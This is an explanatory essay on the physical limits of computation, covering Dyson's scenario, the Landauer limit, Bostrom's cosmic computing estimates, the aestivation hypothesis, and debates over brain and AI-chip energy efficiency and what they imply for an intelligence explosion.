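Total subjective time grows without limit as t^(1/4), so the universe must become 16 times older for it to double. The total energy used is finite. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, Dyson estimated it at about what the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Dyson's model universe expands forever without speeding up, but in 1998 astronomers found that the real expansion is accelerating. If it continues to accelerate at a constant rate, a horizon surrounds every observer, and light from beyond it can never arrive. The horizon gives off a faint glow, much as Stephen Hawking showed black holes do. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) put the temperature of this glow at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin and calculated that the background radiation would cool to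 that level in about 1.4 trillion years. After that, the surroundings would get no colder. One joule could then erase about 4 × 10⁵² bits, so a finite store of energy would allow only a finite amount of thought.

Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, replied to Dyson that life "cannot be eternal" (quoted in Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*). Besides their argument from the temperature floor, they argued that a finite physical system has a lowest possible energy, so nobody can keep scaling its energies down as Dyson's rule requires. Freese and Kinney reject the second argument in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, and describe universes that accelerate in other ways, in which life could persist indefinitely.

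According to Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson's scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but Dyson showed in 2007 that the core of the scheme could survive Krauss and Starkman's criticism with analog computers. The temperature floor is the more serious problem, since an analog mind that produces entropy must still expel it. The floor depends on the acceleration staying constant, however, and some astronomical evidence casts doubt on that.

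### Limits on speed and storage

The Landauer limit sets no maximum speed for a computer and no maximum memory, which depend on other laws.

In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann argued that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a related result, that a quantum system with energy E above its lowest state needs at least πħ/(2E) to change into a completely distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light.

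Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied such limits to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. If the laptop uses all its mass-energy (mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules) to compute, it performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. It would appear to an outside observer to be at about a billion kelvin. Each bit can flip 10¹⁹ times per second, or billions of times before light can cross the machine, so most of the work has to be done in parallel. Compressing the laptop into a black hole 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius leaves the total speed unchanged but cuts the memory to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly Bekenstein's maximum for that size. A signal can then cross it in the time a bit takes to flip.

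In the Margolus–Levitin theorem, E is energy that the computer contains and can keep, whereas the Landauer limit concerns energy lost as heat. If every operation of Lloyd's laptop erased a bit into surroundings at room temperature, the heat would use up the laptop's entire mass-energy in about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The laptop can therefore keep running only if nearly all its operations are reversible. A kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy would power about 3 × 10³⁷ erasures at room temperature, however slowly they were done.

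Speed matters little in estimates of how much computing the universe could support. Sandberg and colleagues considered a computer at the final temperature of the universe. If it had only the thermal energy kT, a single step would take more than a hundred billion years. But the speed limit also depends on the mass-energy of the hardware, and even one electron has enough for a step every 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds.

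### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

Writers on the far future use the term "computronium" for matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows. In a 1999 essay on "Jupiter brains", Anders Sandberg considered computers the size of planets. Such a machine could hold a vast memory, and its parts could still communicate quickly, since light travels the length of Jupiter's diameter in about half a second.

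A planet-sized computer intercepts little of a star's light. In 1960 Dyson had suggested that a civilization might capture nearly all of it by surrounding the star with collectors, an arrangement now known as a Dyson sphere. Robert Bradbury extended the idea to several concentric shells of computers, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the nested Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each shell farther out is colder and runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

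This works because computers turn the energy they use into heat, which can still do work if it flows into something colder. Suppose a star's surface is at 5,800 kelvin, and the inner and outer shells around it are at 300 and 30 kelvin. By the standard formula for a perfect heat engine, a joule of heat flowing from 5,800 to 300 kelvin can supply 1 − 300/5,800, or 0.95 joules, of work. The inner shell uses this work for erasures, which turn it back into heat. The full joule then flows to the outer shell and can supply 1 − 30/300, or 0.9 joules, of work. Because the Landauer limit is ten times lower at 30 kelvin, the outer shell can perform more than nine times as many erasures as the inner one.

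A single perfect shell at 30 kelvin could do as much computing as both shells combined, so nesting does not overcome any limit. It does allow some of the computing to happen close to the star, where distances are short. Around the Sun, a 300-kelvin shell would have a radius of 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A 30-kelvin shell would need a radius a hundred times larger to radiate the same power, and a signal would take two days to cross it.

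### Bostrom's 10⁸⁵ operations

The best-known estimate of what such machines could do comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a civilization that sends self-replicating probes from Earth to build Dyson spheres around the stars they reach. According to a LessWrong summary of *Eternity in Six Hours*, an earlier paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, launching the probes would take six hours of the Sun's energy output. The probes could never reach stars beyond a certain distance, because space is expanding.

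The table follows Bostrom's steps, with the mass and lifetime of the stars taken from Sandberg and colleagues.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Stars within reach of probes at 99% of light speed, counted as Suns | 10²⁰ |
| Power of each star | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts |
| Heat per erasure at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
| Operations per second around one star | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Operations per second around all of them | 1.3 × 10⁶⁷ |
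| Time for which a star shines | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds (10 billion years) |
| Total operations | 4 × 10⁸⁴ |

Bostrom's own total is at least about 10⁸⁵ operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the book, equates this with 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. An emulation is a computer simulation of a whole brain detailed enough to think as the original does. The two totals imply 10²⁷ operations for each life of 100 subjective years, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ per subjective second.

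Biological humans would be far fewer. Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has or could have a habitable planet, and that each of these planets supports a billion people at a time for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, 10²⁰ stars would support 10³⁵ lives. Most of the 10⁵⁸ lives therefore depend on digital minds being possible and on their lives counting as human lives.

Bostrom calls 10⁸⁵ a lower bound because the calculation omits several ways to do more computation. Stars turn only 0.07% of their mass into light, so converting the rest into energy would multiply the total by about 1,500. Including gas and dark matter, if they can be used, would bring the reachable mass to about 120 times that of the stars. Running at 30 kelvin instead of 300 would allow ten times as many operations. Reversible computing would free most operations from the Landauer limit, a gain with no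 fixed multiplier. A reader discussing Bostrom's passage on LessWrong cites a ceiling of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ operations, which Krauss and Starkman derived from the accelerating expansion of the universe.

Other assumptions could lower the total. Probes at half the speed of light would reach about 1/36 as much stellar mass. The estimate also assumes that each operation erases one bit, but multiplying two numbers with ordinary irreversible logic erases hundreds or thousands. If a simulated brain needs such multiplications, the number of lives falls by the same factor unless the intermediate steps are reversible. Finally, the calculation assumes that no aliens would prevent one civilization from using the whole reachable region.

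These corrections are small compared with the effects of the temperature and reversibility assumptions, so 10⁸⁵ is a reasonable lower bound on what physics permits, though it does not predict what will happen. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* (2021) estimates the expected number of future lives to be on the order of 10³⁰. An estimate that low implies a probability below one in 10²⁸ for Bostrom's full 10⁵⁸ lives, unless it leaves that possibility out.

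Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) used much smaller inputs of 10¹³ stars in our local supercluster (a large group of galaxy clusters) and 10⁴² operations per second around each star. It calculated that every century of delay in colonizing them loses 10³⁸ potential lives. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* uses the same rate per star with 4 × 10²⁰ stars. The Landauer limit alone explains the increase from 10⁴² to 10⁴⁷, because the later estimate assumes hardware about as efficient as irreversible computing can be.

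### Sleeping until the universe cools

Bostrom listed waiting for a colder universe among the ways to exceed the 10⁸⁵. Sandberg and colleagues based a proposed solution to the Fermi paradox on this idea. The paradox is the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations when they have had so much time to arise and spread. They suggested that older civilizations may already have taken control of their regions and now be aestivating, the biological term for sleeping through a hot season.

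Today's background temperature is about 10³⁰ times the final one, so each joule could eventually support about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can now. The mass-energy of the Earth would then support more erasures than the mass-energy of the observable universe could today.

A civilization's own waste heat would keep it from reaching the full factor. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, even one the size of a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat of a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects would limit how reliably matter can store bits, and further cooling would not help. The background will cool to 10⁻⁸ kelvin in about 270 billion years. A civilization at that temperature could perform 10⁹³ erasures using the ordinary matter of one supercluster and the power of a large present-day power station. If it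 had to finish in 10³³ years, before its protons decayed, it would have to run faster and hotter. The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for this case, but its figures for power, time and temperature yield about 10⁹⁰.

The hypothesis also needs sleeping civilizations to be patient, well coordinated and able to defend their territory. They should want to stop natural processes from wasting the resources they are saving. Sandberg and colleagues argue that they could leave the stars burning, since starlight carries off so little mass. But gathering distant galaxies before cosmic expansion carries them out of reach would multiply a supercluster's resources by hundreds or thousands, and we see no sign of this, though it would be very visible.

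In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel raise a more basic objection, that the argument allows a civilization to dispose of entropy only by releasing heat into the background radiation. The universe today is full of matter that has not reached its maximum entropy. A computer can move entropy into that matter bit for bit, regardless of the temperature of the background radiation.

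Szilard's one-molecule engine shows how this is possible. In one expansion, the molecule absorbs kT ln 2 of heat and does the same amount of work, which is enough to erase one bit. The erasure then releases the same amount of heat. No energy goes into the sky, and the only net change is the transfer of one bit of entropy from the memory to the gas. T cancels, so the exchange works equally well at 300 kelvin and at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin.

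Using the compressed gas to erase a bit today reduces the number of bits the civilization can erase in the distant future by exactly one. The gas still has all its energy, which the civilization can release later into a much colder sky. The extra bit of entropy reduces the work available then by kT ln 2 at the future temperature, which is the energy needed for one erasure. The civilization loses 10³⁰ future erasures for each bit erased today only if it releases its energy as heat into today's relatively warm sky.

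Real transfers would fall short of this ideal. If Norton is right about fluctuations, each step also creates at least several k of entropy. But this minimum entropy is the same at every temperature, so it adds as much to an erasure today as to one in the future.

Despite the rebuttal, the factor of 10³⁰ remains correct as a comparison between releasing heat now and releasing it later. A very long-lived civilization might still have to delay most of its erasures. A supercluster contains roughly 10⁷² atoms, and if each could absorb a few tens of bits, they would allow about 10⁷³ erasures, far short of the 10⁹³ possible at 10⁻⁸ kelvin. But the rebuttal removes the hypothesis's reason for sleeping in the meantime. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have also objected that aestivating civilizations give up whatever they could have done while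 awake. Sandberg and colleagues thought this loss small, because an advanced civilization would have little left to learn from the present universe. If delay brings no gain, however, even a small loss is a reason to stay awake. A civilization that wanted to save energy for the cold future would also have a reason to collect matter now, before cosmic expansion carries it away.

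## Brains, AI chips and the intelligence explosion, 2020–2026

Bostrom divided the power of the stars by the Landauer limit to estimate how many operations they could support. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did the same for the human brain. Carlsmith wanted to know how much computing power a machine needs to perform tasks as well as a brain, to help judge when AI might do so. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as multiplying two numbers) a computer performs each second.

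### Carlsmith's limit method

A brain uses about 20 watts. At body temperature (310 kelvin), the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Cold weather does not raise this limit, because the brain releases its entropy into the blood and skull, which stay warm.

To turn this into a cap on FLOP/s, Carlsmith also had to assume that each FLOP stands for at least one erased bit. Ordinary chips easily meet this assumption. A chip that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer erases at least 8 bits, or about 512 with efficient present-day circuits. At 512 bits each, a chip running on 20 watts could do at most about 10¹⁹ such multiplications a second. But nobody knows whether the brain computes this way. If it relies on steps that erase very little, matching it could take more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith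 compares the method to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the mortar in the old one, which works only if the old bridge is brick.

The physicist Jess Riedel found the assumption very reasonable in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). To dodge a flying rock, for example, the brain has to discard a lot of information as it reduces trillions of incoming photons to a choice between left and right. His one condition was that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead, and he would be shocked if it couldn't.

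David Wolpert, who works on the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, was more reserved in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). He accepts the figure as a back-of-the-envelope bound on erasures but says that a rigorous version would need a large research project. Landauer's formula assumes a random bit and surroundings at a single temperature, whereas the brain constantly takes in new information, its bits are correlated over long distances, and it exchanges heat with several parts of its surroundings. Wolpert also doubts that reversible computing could save energy, because a machine must erase its stored history before being reused. Bennett's method of running the computation backwards answers most of that objection, since it leaves only the input and the answer to erase.

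Carlsmith thought the cap was probably right, but mainly because of evidence about the brain's hardware. Cells get their energy from ATP molecules, each of which releases about 25 kT. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules for the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of them a second, which gives a cap of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, well below the one from the Landauer limit.

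Carlsmith's best guess is far lower still, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and isn't based on thermodynamics. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and each receives a signal every one to ten seconds. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain at under 10%.

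### Cannell's case that brains are nearly optimal

If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, each FLOP uses about 7 million times as much energy as the Landauer limit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, according to a passage by Jacob Cannell quoted in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI, and a millionfold gap would leave those systems a lot of room to improve hardware.

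Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the minimum energy per bit in a practical computer is much higher than the Landauer limit. Thermal motion carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of about exp(−E/kT). If the barrier equals the Landauer limit, that probability is one half, and the bit is useless. At 1 electronvolt, or 39 kT at room temperature, it is about 10⁻¹⁷. A chip with billions of transistors switching a billion times a second needs roughly this reliability, so Cannell takes 1 electronvolt, 56 times the Landauer limit, as the energy of a reliable bit.

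Cannell then applies this energy per bit to interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between the parts of a chip or a brain. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses that energy again to pass on the bit. The total is around 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), or around 10 if the wire uses a tenth of the energy and corrects the resulting errors. Wires in real chips lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which Cannell saw as strong support for the model.

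By this estimate, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt and its synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt, out of a total Cannell put at 10 watts. That would put the brain's energy use within about ten times the practical limit for its size. Cannell also estimated that a 2021 GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, used a few hundred electrons to switch each transistor when one might be enough. That placed GPUs about 100 times above the limit, or closer to 10 times when he included the wiring.

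If brains were a million times less energy-efficient than the best practical hardware, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI matched people, and AI systems might make that progress much faster. If brains are already near the limit, as Cannell believed, matching them would use up most of the possible hardware improvement, so he expected a slower takeoff.

### The 2023 replies

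In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, invited people to test them. The post received more than a hundred comments.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, distinguishes the energy that holds a bit in place from the energy that erasing it must release. A memory can hold a bit behind a barrier of 1 electronvolt, and its operator can recover most of that energy when lowering the barrier. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. The bead experiment in Lyon supports this, because slow erasures released only a fraction of the barrier's energy.

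Cannell answered that any conventional computer does lose the whole energy of the bit, and that the essay was about conventional irreversible machines, the only kind people know how to build at scale. That is a fair description of today's chips, but reversible chips are designed to avoid this loss. Cannell agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" more consistently.

The estimates depend heavily on which limit is used. Cannell estimates that an analog device such as a synapse needs about 6,000 electronvolts to multiply with 8-bit precision. DaemonicSigil says a digital device needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, which is the energy needed to erase the two inputs if every step in between is reversible. An ordinary multiplier with 512 erasures would need about 9 electronvolts at the Landauer limit, or about 500 at Cannell's figure for the energy per bit, not counting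 the energy used by wires.

The physicist Steven Byrnes rejected the wire model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He argued that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. For example, all the data on Earth travels around the Sun every year without using any energy. When the voltage rises at one end of a short chip wire, it rises along the whole wire, so the wire never contains a row of separate bits that must be copied from one to the next.

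Byrnes instead attributes the losses in real chips to the high voltage in their wires. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. Chipmakers use the higher voltage for both transistors and wires. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose roughly a million times more than they need to. For a typical chip wire, the loss is around 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, so Byrnes's explanation fits the measured losses as well as Cannell's model does. Tiny voltage converters or a new type of switch could in principle remove most of the loss, but Byrnes doesn't expect either in commercial chips soon.

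Another user, spxtr, looked for a real wire that loses less energy than Cannell's claimed minimum of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The calculation, which Gietelink Oldenziel reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, assumes 1 watt of signal sent into 100 metres of thick coaxial cable. The cable turns 906 milliwatts into heat and could in theory carry up to 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. No practical receiver would reach that bit rate, but even at a tenth of it the loss would be well under Cannell's minimum.

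Such a cable can't fit inside a chip, and Cannell replied that wires can save energy by taking up more space. He also regretted calling the limit "fundamental", and now defended a trade-off between size, speed and energy. As evidence, he noted that the brain's insulated nerve fibres and the copper wires in chips lose similar amounts of energy, though the two arose independently. The similarity is a reason to think better wires are hard to make, but it doesn't show that physics rules them out.

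Gietelink Oldenziel became "much more skeptical" and judged the tile model probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. This assessment seems right. Yudkowsky's millionfold figure is about right for the gap between the brain and the Landauer limit, and Cannell's argument is about how much of that gap conventional engineering could close.

### How far AI chips are from the limit

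Carlsmith compared the energy use of Nvidia's V100 GPU with the Landauer limit. The V100 performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 300 watts, so each FLOP takes 3 picojoules (3 × 10⁻¹² joules), about a billion times the limit at room temperature.

More recent figures are similar. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that a language model uses 1.8 joules and on the order of 10¹² FLOPs to generate a token (a word or part of one). That is 1.8 picojoules per FLOP, or 6 × 10⁸ times the limit. The gap depends on what one includes. Figures in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) imply a gap of roughly 10⁸ for chips doing 4-bit arithmetic at their peak speed. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the energy of a whole system at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, which is up to 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times the limit.

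Published gaps range much more widely than this, because they make different assumptions about how many bits a computer has to erase.

| Erasures assumed | Energy used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| One for each switch of a logic gate | 10³ to 10⁶ |
| One for each FLOP | 6 × 10⁸ |
| Twelve for each token | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

The first and last rows are estimates by Litowitz and colleagues. A FLOP involves hundreds or thousands of gate switches, and a token involves about a trillion FLOPs. The token estimate counts only the roughly 12 bits of information in the token itself, so it compares today's chips with a reversible computer that does all the intermediate work without dissipating any energy. If each FLOP erased 512 bits, as an ordinary 8-bit multiplication does, the minimum would be about 1.5 microjoules per token, and the gap for the same chip would shrink from 5 × 10¹⁹ to about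 a million.

Conventional chips can't close even that millionfold gap. *Predictive first-principles simulations* gives about 100 kT per switch as the practical minimum for reliable logic, though neural networks tolerate some errors and could use less. An 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors. If each switched once at 100 kT, a multiplication would take 1.2 femtojoules, about 1,500 times less than the 1.8 picojoules above. This possible reduction is larger than Cannell's figure of 10 to 100 times because his figure takes the chip's design as given, and AI chips use a lot of their energy to fetch data.

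In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that a GPU running a brain-sized network 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts just to fetch the connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away. The brain stores its connection strengths in the synapses that use them. Chips could copy that arrangement without bringing the energy used per switch any closer to the Landauer limit.

AI chips are much closer to the brain's energy efficiency than to the Landauer limit. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in a survey fell below the low end of that range, but the gap may close within a decade.

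### What this means for an intelligence explosion

Cannell said his main target was a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and quickly becomes vastly more capable on its existing hardware. Another commenter pointed out that new code doesn't change a chip's thermodynamic efficiency. The Landauer limit restricts how many bits a computer can erase with each joule, but it doesn't determine how many erasures it takes to prove a theorem or design a drug, and better methods can reduce that number. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Cannell argues against a sudden jump in software on the grounds that the brain's algorithms are also efficient, but he admits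 that this argument is less quantitative than the one about hardware.

Energy is also a small part of the cost of intelligence. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell imagined running brain-sized AI agents at 1 kilowatt each, 100 times the power of a brain. He thought the waste hardly mattered, because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. At the US industrial price of 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each agent would cost less than 10 cents an hour.

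Critics added that an AI company can buy more chips. Cannell replied that this takes time, and that in 2023 Nvidia was making fewer than a million high-end GPUs a year. Supply does matter at a large enough scale, since a billion 1-kilowatt agents would need 1,000 of the 1,250 gigawatts that US power stations can generate. More efficient chips would let the same power stations support more agents. But factories and power stations set this constraint, and it would slow an explosion lasting days far more than one lasting years.

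Evidence from 2026 bears on the question more directly than thermodynamics does. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

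A blogger offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's may have done the same a year later for the same reason, with AI assistance contributing little.

Later in November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Here too, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed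 the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability because, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Both findings show progress speeding up on conventional chips that are far from the Landauer limit, though neither proves that an intelligence explosion has begun. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious, taking the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.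 Even if AI supplies unlimited labour, a shortage of computing power for testing ideas could still slow research.

At that point, chip efficiency would determine how many experiments a data centre could run on its power supply. If chips still dissipate a million times the Landauer limit for each bit they erase, their efficiency could double about 20 times before they reached the limit. Engineering problems would probably stop conventional designs after about 10 doublings.
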